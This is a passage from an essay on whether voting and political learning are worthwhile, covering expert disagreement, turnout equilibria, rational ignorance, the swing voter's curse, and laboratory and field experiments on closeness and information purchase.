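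Lane goes further than Brennan and Freiman, and argues that in some elections no layperson can vote well, however hard they study. Voting well requires justified beliefs about the issues. When experts are widely split on an issue, a layperson should suspend judgment, because expert testimony supports both sides and the evidence must be too hard for an amateur to sort out. If an election is mostly about such issues, laypeople can't vote well, so they have no duty to, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Lane concludes that they have no duty to vote in such an election either, since voting badly is wrong.

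In 2015 the University of Chicago's business school asked 43 economists whether raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2020 would substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers. Twenty-six percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 38 percent were uncertain. The next year, voters in Washington State had to decide whether to raise their state's minimum from $9.47 to $13.50.

Lane accepts that one important issue on which the experts agree, such as whether humans are changing the climate, can be enough to decide a vote. Lane aims the argument more at referendums, party primaries and countries where the main parties all accept the science. Lane also points out the odd consequence that if a party that had rejected climate science came to accept it, voters could lose their only justified basis for choosing, and with it their duty to vote.

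Voters can still act on probabilities. Suppose you are as uncertain as the economists and put the chance of serious job losses at 50 percent. If the higher wage would be worth $100 per person without the losses and cost $60 per person with them, its expected value is $20 per person. With our usual million people and T at 1 in 75,000, a vote for the higher wage is worth $133.

Lane answers that this runs into the same problem again. To fill in the $100 and the $60, you need beliefs about what happens in each case, and the experts may disagree about that too. You could split each case into smaller ones, for instance by asking whether unemployment would lower inflation, but that gives the experts more outcomes to disagree about, and at some point you have to accept a belief without breaking it down further.

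I don't think this argument works, and neither would most people who make decisions for a living. The $60 can be a rough average over outcomes that nobody can predict exactly, like the average an insurer uses to price storm coverage, so nobody has to believe it will be the actual outcome. Lane is right that the averages need some basis, and that a voter with no reason to give one side the larger number has no reason to vote for that side. The expected benefit is then zero, but in other cases it may still be possible to estimate. Lane also thinks a 55 to 45 split among experts can't justify a belief, partly because experts copy one another. But it could still justify putting the chance that the majority is right at 52 percent, which is worth $27 in the even race.

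The Washington example is also weaker than it looks, because the economists answered a question about one effect of a larger, nationwide increase. Someone could share their uncertainty about jobs and still have a justified view on whether the state measure was worth the risk.

Expert disagreement weakens the case for studying an issue more than it weakens the case for voting. If economists who have spent their careers on the minimum wage are split, a weekend of reading is unlikely to raise your accuracy by ten points. Even a small gain would take a great deal of study, so you might as well vote on what you already know, or not vote.

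### Is a tentative judgment enough?

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks it is worth becoming informed before you vote. In *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis*, he argues that a voter needs only a justified leaning towards one candidate and a race that is likely to be close. He says a simple rule can supply the leaning, such as opposing a candidate who is openly authoritarian and undermines democratic norms.

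Such a rule will sometimes pick the worse candidate, for reasons the voter can't foresee. But Chappell says unforeseen effects should be about as likely to favor one candidate as the other, so they cancel out in expectation. A vote can be worth casting even when it is probably for the worse candidate. If there is a 40 percent chance that A is better by $300 per person and a 60 percent chance that B is better by $100, voting for A gains $60 per person on average. The formula with q assumes equal stakes either way, so the expected benefit replaces it in cases like this one.

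A commenter on Chappell's post suggests that the unknowns might not cancel out, because American politics tends to swing back and a good president may bring on a bad successor. Chappell admits that this troubles him more than Brennan's argument does, and that he would stop caring about elections if every gain really provoked an equal loss. He doubts that it does, because many reforms last. Public services, for example, tend to become popular and stay once people have them. I would add that a partial backlash only reduces b. If half of every gain is later lost, a vote worth $133 is worth $67 instead.

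Chappell's reply refutes the claim that uncertainty alone makes voting pointless. It doesn't answer Caplan's argument about systematic bias, because Chappell explicitly sets such bias aside and assumes that the voter is unbiased.

Barnett responds to all of these objections by distinguishing whether voting is rational given what voters actually believe from whether it is rational given what they ought to believe on their evidence. In his example, Charlie thinks that a candidate called Daisy is the messiah and that he has a 50 percent chance of deciding the election for her. Charlie should obviously vote given those beliefs, but we can't infer from this whether voting is a good idea. Barnett is interested in what a voter ought to believe, so he assumes a well-informed citizen. He suggests that his conclusion may be compatible with those of Caplan, Brennan and Freiman.

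Becoming informed before you vote may well be worthwhile. A vote can be worth $667 when a well-informed person casts it and nothing when Charlie does. Most voters are better informed than Charlie but less informed than that person. They and Charlie still need to know whether to become better informed before voting.

### Study, vote or stay home?

For someone who counts everyone's interests equally, the answer depends on how accurate they already are and how quickly they learn. The table gives the net value of each choice in the even race, counting staying home as zero and subtracting $20 for the trip and $20 for each hour of study.

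| Accuracy now | Vote now | Study first, on the original curve | Study first, if it is ten times slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40%, without knowing it | −$153 | depends on whether study removes the bias | depends on whether study removes the bias |
| 50% | −$20 | $202 | $2 |
| 60% | $113 | $222 | not worth it |
| 70% | $247 | $282 | not worth it |
| 90% | $513 | not worth it | not worth it |

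Chappell's voter, who has a tentative but justified leaning, is in the 60 percent row and should at least vote. Barnett's well-informed citizen is near the bottom and doesn't need to study more. Brennan and Freiman would put most people at 50 percent or below, improving only slowly with study, where staying home costs society $2 at most. In Lane's view, when an election depends on disputed questions, laypeople stay at 50 percent however much they study, so they have no duty to vote or to study. A purely selfish voter should neither study nor vote in any row, unless they enjoy it.

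The comparison with charity changes the results in the table more than any of these disagreements. Eleven hours of study and one of voting cost about $242 in wages. The vote does $444 of good, while giving that money to a charity that does 100 times as much good per dollar would do about $24,000. Freiman's case against politics is therefore much stronger against studying than against voting, at least for people who would work the extra hours and give the money away.

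In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, Freiman recommends a division of labor in which some people cast informed and unbiased votes while others earn money to donate. He compares this to dentistry, which some people need to practice but not everyone. But dentists get paid for their work and informed voters don't, so this arrangement relies on a few people becoming informed without weighing whether it benefits them personally.

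## What happens when every voter makes the same calculation?

The earlier sections covered what one person should do if everyone else's behavior is fixed. But other voters can make the same calculation, and if they all stayed home as a result, one vote would decide the election. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice.

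### How many self-interested people would vote?

Owen and Grofman work out an equilibrium for citizens who all have the same cost of voting, C, and the same benefit, B, if their candidate wins. Each citizen decides at random whether to vote, with the same probability of voting, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If few people vote, the chance of being pivotal multiplied by B is greater than C, so more people turn out. If many vote, it is less than C and some drop out. In equilibrium the chance equals C/B, so everyone is indifferent between voting and staying home, and is willing to choose at random.

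When the electorate is evenly divided, the square-root law turns this into √(2/(πn)) = C/B, or

n = 2B²/(πC²).

If voting costs $20 and the result is worth $20,000 to each person, about 640,000 people vote. That figure counts making or breaking a tie as a full win, as Owen and Grofman do. If a coin toss settles ties, the number falls to about 160,000. Neither number depends on how many people are eligible, so 160,000 voters would be 16 percent of a city of a million or 0.16 percent of a country of 100 million. With the $100 stake used in earlier sections, only about four people would vote.

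A lean reduces turnout further. On Owen and Grofman's counting, about 10,000 people vote if 51 percent support one candidate, and about 200 if 60 percent do. (They give 380,000 for a 50.1 percent lean, but their own equation gives about 242,000.)

Full turnout can also be an equilibrium if everyone knows exactly how many supporters each side has. Suppose each candidate has 500. If all 1,000 supporters vote, the candidates tie, and anyone who stayed home would make their own side lose. Everyone votes because each vote is pivotal. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal introduced turnout games with known numbers of supporters in 1983 and conjectured that they can have several equilibria, which Nöldeke (2015) confirmed. But full turnout depends on the exact numbers, because hardly anyone expects to be pivotal if the split might be 510 to 490. Heese, in *On Political Information and Culture*, cites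 later work showing that high-turnout equilibria can collapse when people are unsure what others prefer, how burdensome others find voting, or how many voters there are.

### What if people misjudge their influence?

Meir and Ghalme keep the cost-benefit rule but allow a wide range of beliefs about the chance of being pivotal. These beliefs depend on the expected number of voters and the expected margin. In equilibrium, people vote exactly when their cost of voting, divided by what they would gain from winning, is no higher than what they believe their chance of being pivotal to be.

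The important case is an expected tie. If the belief still shrinks to zero there as the electorate grows, Meir and Ghalme call it strongly vanishing. The coin-flip model is an example, because T falls like 1/√n in an even race. If the belief shrinks to zero at every other expected margin but never falls below some fixed level at an expected tie, they call it weakly vanishing.

Suppose that 600,000 people prefer A and 400,000 prefer B. All of B's supporters and 100,000 of A's enjoy voting enough to outweigh the burden. For A's other 500,000 supporters, the burden ranges evenly from nothing to the full value of A's victory. If only the people who enjoy voting turn out, B wins by 400,000 to 100,000. Nobody expects a close race, so the other 500,000 stay home and the less popular candidate wins. With strongly vanishing beliefs, every equilibrium approaches this one as the electorate grows.

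With weakly vanishing beliefs, this equilibrium still exists, but so do others in which the race is nearly tied. If people estimate their chance of being pivotal as 1/(m√n), where m is the expected margin as a share of the vote, and the estimate is capped somewhere above 60 percent, then in one equilibrium about 300,000 of A's reluctant supporters vote and A's expected lead is about 1,500 votes out of 800,000. This equilibrium is stable because if some of A's supporters drop out, the expected margin narrows, voting seems more worthwhile, and they come back. A wins about 95 percent of the time, the figure Meir and Ghalme derive for beliefs of this form.

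More generally, the belief might be proportional to 1/(m^α × n^β). If influence seems to fade quickly as the electorate grows, only a tiny expected margin keeps people voting, and chance can easily overturn it. In a growing electorate, A's probability of winning approaches certainty if α is more than 2β and one half if α is less. (Meir and Ghalme's text has these two cases the wrong way round, but their lemma about how fast the margin shrinks implies this order.)

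These equilibria produce realistic turnout, but some voters in them greatly overestimate their chance of deciding the election. In the example, the most reluctant voters believe that chance is 60 percent, when the true chance of a tie is about 1 in 4,500.

Altruism can also sustain turnout without the false belief. When a tie is the expected result, the prize is large enough if it grows at least as fast as √n, and for someone who cares about everyone affected, it grows faster. Evren (2012) shows in *Altruism and Voting* that turnout can be substantial in electorates of any size if some voters are altruistic and nobody knows what share of each side they make up. Because that share is unknown, the vote split stays uncertain, and the growing prize makes up for the falling chance of a tie.

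### When is turnout too high, and when too low?

Suppose that two people want different candidates, that winning is worth $100 to each, and that voting costs $20. If both stay home, a coin toss decides the election and each has an expected $50. If both vote, they tie, the coin still decides, and each has an expected $30 after the cost of voting. Yet voting raises each person's expected winnings by $50 whatever the other does, which is more than the $20 cost, so both vote. They would be better off if they could agree to stay home.

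Börgers (2001), in *Costly Voting*, extends this to electorates in which each person is equally likely to support either side. Krasa and Polborn (2005), in *Is Mandatory Voting Better than Voluntary Voting?*, explain the reasoning. Your vote for A matters only if the other votes are tied or A is one behind. In a tie, your vote helps as many of the other voters as it hurts. If A is one behind, it hurts one more of them than it helps. The people who stayed home are equally likely to support either side, so on average your vote does other people a little harm. Selfish voters ignore this harm, so too many people vote. Ghosal and Lockwood make the same point in terms of influence. When one person decides to vote, everyone else is less likely to be pivotal, which makes their votes less valuable.

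Krasa and Polborn show that the conclusion reverses in large electorates that favor one candidate. Suppose 60 percent of a million people prefer A to B, winning is worth $100 to each supporter, and the cost of voting varies evenly from $10 to $30. About 16 people vote, roughly eight on each side. The split is even because the side that expects fewer votes is more often one vote behind, so its supporters are pivotal more often and turn out at a higher rate. Owen and Grofman's figures for such electorates miss this effect because they assume equal turnout rates. A therefore wins only half the time, even though a victory for A would please 200,000 more people than a victory for B. Electing A for certain would be worth $10 million more.

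A small payment to voters can achieve that. If everyone who votes gets $10.10, about 5,000 people find voting worthwhile. About 3,000 of them vote for A, who is practically certain to win, and the 5,000 votes take only about $50,000 worth of time and effort. Compulsory voting would elect A too, but it would cost $20 million, twice what it gains. Krasa and Polborn prove that, in large electorates, compulsory voting beats voluntary voting only if the winner's expected margin is more than twice the average cost of voting, with that cost measured as a share of the benefit from winning. Here the margin is 20 percent, and twice the average cost is 40 percent.

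In real elections, turnout doesn't cancel out the larger side's advantage so completely. Most races in Mulligan and Hunter's sample were far from close, which could not happen if the smaller side always cast as many votes as the larger one. Colin Campbell raised a more realistic worry in a 1999 article, which Krasa and Polborn summarize. The side with more of the people who find voting easiest almost always wins a large election, whatever the rest of the population prefers. Extra turnout then helps society if it comes from the side that finds voting harder.

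The discussion so far has assumed that one voter's gain is another's loss. Ghosal and Lockwood find that when voters mostly want the same thing but differ in what they know, too few of them vote, because each extra vote improves a decision that everyone shares and each voter weighs only their own benefit. Even so, *On the Benefits of Costly Voting* shows that in large elections of this kind, the right candidate almost always wins when voting is voluntary, and people are better off than they would be under compulsory voting.

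### Can a majority choose well if nobody studies?

Downs expected rational ignorance to spoil elections, because each voter would learn almost nothing and the majority would therefore choose no better than a coin toss. Martinelli points out that the majority can do better than that even when each voter learns almost nothing.

In Martinelli's model, candidates A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Some voters are extremists who always support A or always support B, and the expected number of extremists is the same on each side. The rest want the better candidate to win. Each of them buys information that identifies the better candidate with probability 1/2 + x, at a cost of C(x), and votes accordingly.

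A voter keeps learning until the next bit of accuracy costs as much as it is worth, which happens when

C′(x) = T × b.

C′(x) is the marginal cost of accuracy, or the cost per unit of a small increase. T depends on how much the other voters learn, and it goes to zero as the electorate grows, so x does too. Leaving the extremists aside, the better candidate's expected lead among n voters is 2xn votes, while chance typically moves the lead by √n votes. If x shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the expected lead grows faster than the chance variation.

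The result depends on the very first bit of information. C″(0) is the rate at which the marginal cost starts to rise. As the electorate grows:

- If C′(0) = 0 and C″(0) = 0, the probability that the majority chooses correctly approaches 1.
- If C′(0) = 0 and C″(0) is positive but finite, it approaches a value between 1/2 and 1.
- If C′(0) > 0 or C″(0) is infinite, it approaches 1/2.

The cost curve in the previous section, $2,000 × x², is an example of the second case, and a cubic curve, $20,000 × x³, is an example of the first. Reaching 60 percent accuracy costs $20 on both curves, but slight improvements cost much less on the cubic curve. The table compares the two curves when $100 is at stake for each voter, there are almost no extremists, and votes are independent.

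| Other voters (n) | Accuracy, squared cost | Majority is right | Accuracy, cubic cost | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 50.02% | 51.6% | 50.33% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.002% | 51.6% | 50.07% | 92% |
| 100,000,000 | 50.0002% | 51.6% | 50.01% | 98.6% |

A larger electorate can therefore choose correctly more often even though each member knows less, but it can also do worse than one person deciding alone. In Martinelli's example with a squared cost of information, a lone decider would acquire enough information to always choose correctly, while a large electorate chooses correctly only 74 percent of the time.

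The first two conditions on C′ and C″ imply that the first bit of information takes almost no effort to acquire. Martinelli thinks they are not very restrictive if C measures only the effort of paying a little attention. People also pick up some political news without trying. If that alone keeps their accuracy above 50 percent by some fixed amount, the majority is again almost certain to be right in a large electorate.

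The assumption that votes are independent is harder to accept. Suppose a misleading story or some other shared shock can shift the whole vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With a million voters, T is then 1 in 75,000 instead of about 1 in 1,253 or less, so people learn even less. On the cubic curve, their accuracy falls to about 50.015 percent. That edge is so small compared with the shock that the majority is right only about 50.2 percent of the time, instead of 92 percent. Martinelli shows that rational ignorance need not ruin an election, but that result depends on voters' errors canceling out.

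### Why a good result can still mean too little effort

Even when the majority usually chooses well, voters learn less than they would if they could agree on a common level of effort, because each ignores how their own learning benefits the others. In *The Equilibrium Coordination Problem in Elections with Costly Information*, Heese (2022) finds this shortfall in every equilibrium.

In the cubic example with a million voters, the best common accuracy is about 50.25 percent, not 50.07. Reaching it would cost each person about 0.03 cents and remove nearly all of the 8 percent risk of choosing the wrong candidate, a benefit worth about $8 to each. As the electorate grows, the risk and the cost per person both shrink towards zero, and so does the waste per person, though some waste remains in any real electorate.

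Heese also found a second problem. Sometimes you have more reason to learn about politics when other voters learn more, whereas people usually assume that you have less because you can free-ride on what others know. Suppose that A looks better at first glance, and that 20 percent of 1,000 other voters choose A without reading anything. The rest study and choose correctly 60 percent of the time. If B is better, A still gets 52 percent of the vote on average (20 points from the first group and 32 from the second), and your chance of being pivotal is 1 in 88.

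If the readers improve to 62.5 percent, A's expected share falls to 50 percent, and the chance that your vote matters rises to 1 in 40. Their learning makes yours more valuable because it brings a lopsided race closer. If they improve to 70 percent, B pulls ahead and your chance drops to about 1 in 56,000, so their further learning gives you less reason to learn. If A is actually better, A is so far ahead in all these cases that your vote has practically no chance of mattering.

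This makes two equilibria possible. In one, enough people study for the better candidate to win almost every time. In the other, so many people vote for A without studying, and the rest learn so little, that A almost always wins even when B is better. Heese proves that both exist in large electorates whenever C′(0) = C″(0) = 0 and voters start with even a slight preference for one candidate. The bad equilibrium exists however little effort the first bit of information takes, and Heese gives an example with only 21 voters in which both equilibria exist. Martinelli's condition therefore guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will end up in it.

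Heese interprets the two equilibria as different political cultures, and suggests that campaigns that only make information easier to get may fail because they don't change what people expect of one another. That is possible, but we can't tell from the theory whether a campaign failed for that reason or because few people read its leaflets.

### The swing voter's curse

Information also affects who should vote. Suppose you and an expert want the same thing and are choosing between A and B. The expert is right 90 percent of the time, and you are right 60 percent of the time. If only the expert votes, the group chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. If you vote too, you are both right 54 percent of the time. You disagree 42 percent of the time, and then a coin toss decides, which is right half the time. The group's chance of choosing correctly falls to 54 + 21 = 75 percent.

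Your opinion is better than a coin flip, yet voting on it does harm because your vote matters only when you disagree with the expert, and in those cases you are right only one time in seven. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer named this problem the swing voter's curse in 1996. To decide whether to vote, you need to know how likely you are to be right when your vote changes the result, which can be much lower than your overall chance of being right.

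An uninformed vote can still be useful if it cancels a biased one. Suppose you know nothing about the candidates, and the other two voters are an expert who is never wrong and a partisan who always votes for A. If you abstain, the group gets the right answer whenever A is better but only half the time when B is, because the expert and the partisan tie. If you always vote for B, you cancel the partisan's vote and the expert decides every time. When A and B are equally likely to be better, this raises the group's accuracy from 75 to 100 percent.

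*Aggregating Information by Voting*, by the economist Joseph McMurray, shows that a sizable share of a large electorate should vote, even though there are always many people who know more than they do. In the model, voting is free, everyone wants the better candidate to win, and people's accuracy in judging which candidate is better varies continuously from 50 to 100 percent. Those above a certain accuracy vote and the others abstain.

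The swing voter's curse comes from races in which the other votes leave the candidates one vote apart. The better candidate is more often one ahead than one behind, so a mistaken vote is more likely to change the result than a correct one. As the electorate grows, the better candidate's expected lead grows, but so does the spread of possible leads, and the ratio of that candidate's one-vote wins to one-vote losses levels off. In effect, McMurray's condition for a large electorate is that a person should vote if their odds of being right are at least the square root of the average voter's odds.

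If accuracy is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, the cutoff is about 71 percent and 59 percent of people vote. Voters are right 85 percent of the time on average, or odds of about 5.8 to 1. The square root of that is 2.4, and odds of 2.4 to 1 correspond to the 71 percent cutoff. Some of these voters know less than the average citizen, who is right 75 percent of the time, but their votes still improve the result. In another of McMurray's examples, where even the best-informed person is 51 percent accurate, 56 percent of people vote.

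McMurray proves that this level of turnout is also best for the group. Keeping the less informed voters away would lose useful judgments, while forcing everyone to vote would give poorly informed opinions the same weight as well-informed ones. Better information has mixed effects on turnout, because learning more makes a person more willing to vote but makes everyone else more willing to defer.

The curse is much weaker in a close election. If the average voter is 52.5 percent accurate, which produces an expected margin of 5 points, the cutoff is only about 51.3 percent, slightly below the 51.5 percent needed to justify a $20 trip in the previous section's even race. Deferring to others also makes sense only if they want what you want. Experts who would gain from a policy that hurts you may correctly choose the candidate who is better for them but worse for you.

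## Do people respond to closeness, and do they learn too little?

The models in the previous section assume that people weigh their chance of changing the result when they decide whether to vote and how much to learn. Researchers have tested this assumption by having small groups play games for money and by sending messages to real voters.

### Why high turnout in close races proves little

If people weigh their influence, more of them should vote in close races. But a close race also attracts advertising, donations, canvassers and reporters, and any of these can bring out people who have never thought about the chance of a tie. Higher turnout can also narrow the margin, as when a campaign gets more of the trailing candidate's supporters to the polls.

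The link between closeness and turnout is also weaker than commonly assumed. In *Pivotality and Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2014) compared turnout with the winner's margin in each state for the 12 US presidential elections from 1964 to 2008 and found little support for the idea that competition brings out voters. In five of those elections, turnout tended to be higher in the less competitive states. They also cite an estimate that turnout is only two percentage points higher in battleground states than elsewhere, a difference that the campaigning there could easily explain.

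Before every presidential election since 1952, the American National Election Study has asked people how close they expect the race to be. Among nearly 28,000 respondents up to 2008, those who expected a close race were 7 percentage points more likely to report voting. Enos and Fowler found that the gap fell to 4 points after they allowed for whether people had voted in the previous presidential election, and to 2 after they also allowed for things like age, education and political knowledge.

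They then checked whether people who expected a close race this time had been more likely to vote four years earlier, and found the same 7-point gap. Expecting a close race now can't have caused anyone to vote four years ago, so most of the original gap probably reflects what kind of person expects a close race. Some voters may also convince themselves the race is close because they want their vote to matter.

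### Elections in the laboratory

An experimenter can change how close an election is without changing anything else. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, split groups of up to 51 people into two teams of known size. Each person had their own cost of voting, and every member of the team with more votes won a prize, even those who hadn't voted.

To see what self-interested players should do, suppose that winning is worth $10 and a tie $5, so a vote that makes or breaks a tie is worth $5. Each person's cost of voting is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $5.50. The table shows equilibrium turnout.

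| People in the group | Split between the teams | Turnout, larger team | Turnout, smaller team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 5 to 4 | 45% | 46% |
| 9 | 6 to 3 | 37% | 41% |
| 51 | 26 to 25 | 24% | 24% |
| 51 | 34 to 17 | 17% | 21% |

The theory predicts lower turnout in larger groups, higher turnout when the teams within a group are nearly equal in size, and higher turnout on the smaller team when they aren't. Levine and Palfrey observed all three patterns, but fewer people voted than predicted in the smallest groups, and more did in the larger ones.

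Kuo and Wang (2013) repeated the nine-person version in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*. Closeness and being on the smaller team again raised turnout, but turnout was significantly higher overall, and a model that allows for mistakes explained only part of the excess. The highest cost at which each person was willing to vote also responded strongly to whether votes had been pivotal in earlier rounds.

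That is good evidence that people respond to influence when they have a lot of it. In the 5-to-4 game above, a vote makes or breaks a tie about half the time, and even in the close 51-person game it does so about a quarter of the time, so players soon see it happen. Someone who votes in national elections all their life will almost certainly never see it, so they can't learn from experience how much their vote matters.

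### Telling voters that a race is close

Field experiments avoid this problem by changing what real voters believe about a real election. For *One in a Million* (2020), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues asked people during the 2010 elections for US state governors how close they thought the race would be, showed them a poll, and asked again. Some saw a poll that suggested a close race, and others saw one that didn't.

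People overestimated the chance of a very close result. They changed their beliefs about closeness in response to the polls, but those beliefs had no effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in the 2014 governors' elections also found little relationship between the polls people saw and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

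The calculus of voting predicts that a selfish voter with accurate beliefs will not respond to closeness. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz joked in 1987 that closeness raises the chance of being pivotal the way being tall raises a man's chance of bumping his head on the moon. In the earlier example with $100 at stake for each person, moving the favorite's expected share from 53 to 50 percent raises the private value of a vote by a small fraction of a cent.

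But the people in this experiment didn't have accurate beliefs. If someone with $1,000 at stake thinks their chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,000, and a poll persuades them that it is 1 in 100, the value they put on voting should rise from 50 cents to $5. That should lead some people who were unsure whether to vote to do so. If many people had beliefs like these, the lack of any response suggests that they don't multiply the chance by the stakes at all. The lack of response is weaker evidence of this if people overestimated only the chance of a narrow result, such as a margin under 1,000 votes, and still thought that their own vote would never decide the election.

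Enos and Fowler tested the idea in an election where one vote had a high chance of deciding the result. In November 2010, a race for the Massachusetts House ended in a tie, with 6,587 votes for each of the two main candidates, and the state held a new election the following May. In a phone survey just before the second election, only 64 percent of registered voters knew it was coming, and 41 percent knew the first had ended in a tie.

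In the last three days before an election, student volunteers phoned registered voters from two randomly chosen lists of 2,955 numbers each. They reminded people on both lists about the election. They also told people on the second list that the previous election had been tied, that one more vote would have decided it, and that the new one would probably be close too. It was close, with a margin of 56 votes, but the extra information had little effect on turnout, and what effect there was came mainly from people who already voted often.

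About 8,000 people voted in the second election, or 20 percent of the district's residents. With an even race and a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of a tie would have been about 1 in 600. A selfish voter whose trip to the polls cost $20 would still have needed a personal stake of $24,000 to justify going. But if the better candidate was worth $100 to each of the district's roughly 40,000 residents, a vote was worth more than $3,000 to them in total. Someone who valued other people's interests at a hundredth of their own should have voted. The weak response therefore counts against the idea that many people vote because they have weighed a small chance of helping a large number of others.

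The calculus of voting can explain why only frequent voters responded. A higher chance of being pivotal can bring out only people who care about the result and whose sense of duty or enjoyment almost outweighs the time and effort of voting. Most such people already vote in many elections. Enos and Fowler conclude that closer elections might even widen the turnout gap between people who usually vote and people who don't.

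Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) dispute that closeness has so little effect. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, they report the result stated in the title. They object that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a different kind of message, such as one about civic duty. A difference in turnout might then come from how persuasive each message was, not from what people believed about the race.

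That objection applies less to the Massachusetts experiment, where both groups got the same reminder. People who got the call about the tie also heard that their vote could matter. That is encouraging in itself, so an effect should have been easier to find. The evidence as a whole is consistent with a small effect of closeness on turnout, but an effect of that size can't explain why millions vote in elections that nobody expects to be close.

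### Do people buy enough information?

Measuring how much people learn before a real election is hard, because nobody knows for certain which candidate was better or how much effort each voter made. In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide which option is right and sell clues about it.

In *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, Mechtenberg and Tyran (2018) put 168 students in Vienna into groups of seven. Each group played the role of a city choosing between two construction companies, only one of which could do the job. Everyone in the group earned €25 if the group chose the right company and nothing if it chose the wrong one. Before voting, each person could buy a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time.

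If nobody buys a signal, the group is right half the time. One informed voter raises this to 60 percent, three to 64.8, five to 68.3 and seven to 71.0. A second, fourth or sixth informed voter adds nothing, because that voter can at most create a tie. The seventh signal is worth €0.69 to the person who buys it and €4.84 to the whole group, or seven times as much. In the earlier examples, the ratio was a million.

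The table compares the share of people who bought a signal with two benchmarks. The selfish prediction is the equilibrium with the most buyers.

| Price of a signal | Selfish prediction | Bought, when told to vote | Bought, after choosing to vote | Best for the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €0.10 | 100% | 76% | 91% | 100% |
| €0.90 | 43% | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| €1.70 | 14% | 55% | 71% | 100% |

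At the two higher prices, people bought far more information than self-interest can explain. If selfish players chose at random instead of agreeing on who should buy, the predictions would be even lower, at 22 and 7 percent. But even at €0.10, people bought less than was best for the group, so they learned too little, though the shortfall was much smaller than Downs's argument suggests. They also bought less as the price rose, so they weren't simply confused or following a fixed rule that voters should be informed.

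The last two columns differ because half the groups could choose how to decide. If at least four of the seven signed a petition, the group voted. Otherwise a computerized "mayor" chose the company. Every group left the choice to the mayor when the mayor was right 90 percent of the time and demanded a vote when that fell to 60 percent. Mechtenberg and Tyran then gave the other groups the same sequence of votes and mayors without a petition.

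A successful petition raised purchases more than cutting the price from €1.70 to €0.90 did. Selection of more public-spirited groups can't explain this, because every group with a weak mayor chose to vote. At every price, groups that had demanded a vote earned more than they would have under the weak mayor, by 12.8 percent at the lowest price and 0.7 percent at the highest. Groups that had to vote earned slightly less at the highest price than they would have under the mayor.

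The petition seems to have worked by changing what people expected of each other. People who thought all six others would buy a signal bought one themselves 88 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for those who thought nobody else would. Selfish players should be less likely to buy a signal if they expect others to, because a signal is worth less when others already have one. Mechtenberg and Tyran suggest that many people are willing to do their share if they expect others to do theirs. They acknowledge that some may instead have assumed everyone else would act as they did.

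This fits Heese's idea that electorates can have different political cultures. In Vienna, however, other people's learning made each further signal less valuable, not more, and people still bought one.

### Do uninformed people abstain?

In a group that shares one goal, a person with no information about which option is better should abstain. With three informed voters, adding one random vote lowers the group's chance of being right from 64.8 to 61.2 percent. One informed voter alone would be right 60 percent of the time, so the random vote removes three quarters of the gain from having the second and third informed voters.

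Mechtenberg and Tyran call uninformed voting rare because it made up only about 10 percent of all decisions in the experiment. But in most of those decisions, the person had bought a signal and so couldn't cast an uninformed vote. People without a signal voted in 258 of 745 cases, or about 35 percent, and abstained in the rest.

The instructions probably helped keep uninformed voting low. They explained that voting without information could harm the group, and people who abstained got a quiz question to answer so that they wouldn't vote out of boredom. According to Mechtenberg and Tyran, rates of uninformed voting were about three times as high in one similar experiment and five times as high in another. Voters in real elections get no such instructions, and many campaigns urge everyone to vote, informed or not.

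McMurray found signs of the swing voter's curse in American survey data. People who knew more about politics were more likely to vote, but among people with equal knowledge, those whose peers knew more were less likely to vote. We would expect this if people leave decisions to those who are better informed.

Surveys can't show that this is the reason, because people with knowledgeable peers differ from others in many ways. Friends can also have the opposite effect. Mechtenberg and Tyran cite studies in which people with politically active friends or partners were more likely to vote, but they point out that people interested in politics may choose each other as friends.

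### Voting on whether to learn

Groups sometimes decide together whether to become informed, as when a parliament votes on a pilot program before changing a law. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) studies how much a member should want the group to become informed.

In their example, a change of policy will either gain you 6 or cost you 1, with equal chances, and keeping the old policy gains you nothing. If you decide alone, you should choose the change, which is worth 2.5 on average. Finding out the result in advance would let you avoid the loss and raise the average to 3, so the information is worth 0.5. Now suppose two other people also vote. If they will reject the change unless the information supports it, the information raises your average from 0 to 3, so it is worth 3 to you. If they will approve the change whatever they learn, the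 information is worth nothing to you.

Figueroa and colleagues tested this with 159 students at a Colombian university, each grouped with two computer players. They first measured what each student would pay for information when the computer players had the same goals as the student. They then changed the goals the computer players might have and asked whether the student would still pay that price.

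For 80 of the students, the information could change which policy they preferred. These students were 42 percentage points more likely to choose the information when the computer players might disagree with them if nobody learned anything. They were 16 to 20 points less likely to choose it when the information itself might cause disagreement. For the other 79 students, the information could only affect how the other players voted, and there was no clear pattern in their choices.

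In the experiment, one student decided whether the whole group learned, so nobody could rely on somebody else to do it. The experiment therefore doesn't test rational ignorance, but it does show that people value information partly for its effect on other people's votes. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that legislatures may approve too few pilot programs. If most members already agree to keep the current policy, they may see new evidence mainly as a source of disagreement.

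### From seven people to a million

Small experiments are most convincing about the direction of people's responses. People vote more when their votes matter more, and buy less information when it costs more. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* describes large elections as a hard case for models based on pivotal votes, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the result, but adds that the models could still be a useful guide. One reason not to reject the models outright is that it is hard to measure what an election is worth to each voter.

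The size of people's response is much harder to generalize from the laboratory to elections. In the Vienna experiment, someone who expected the other six to buy a signal had to pay €1.70 to gain €0.69 personally and €4.15 in total for the others. Buying made sense for anyone who valued the others' gains about a quarter as much as their own, and many people are that generous towards six others in the same room.

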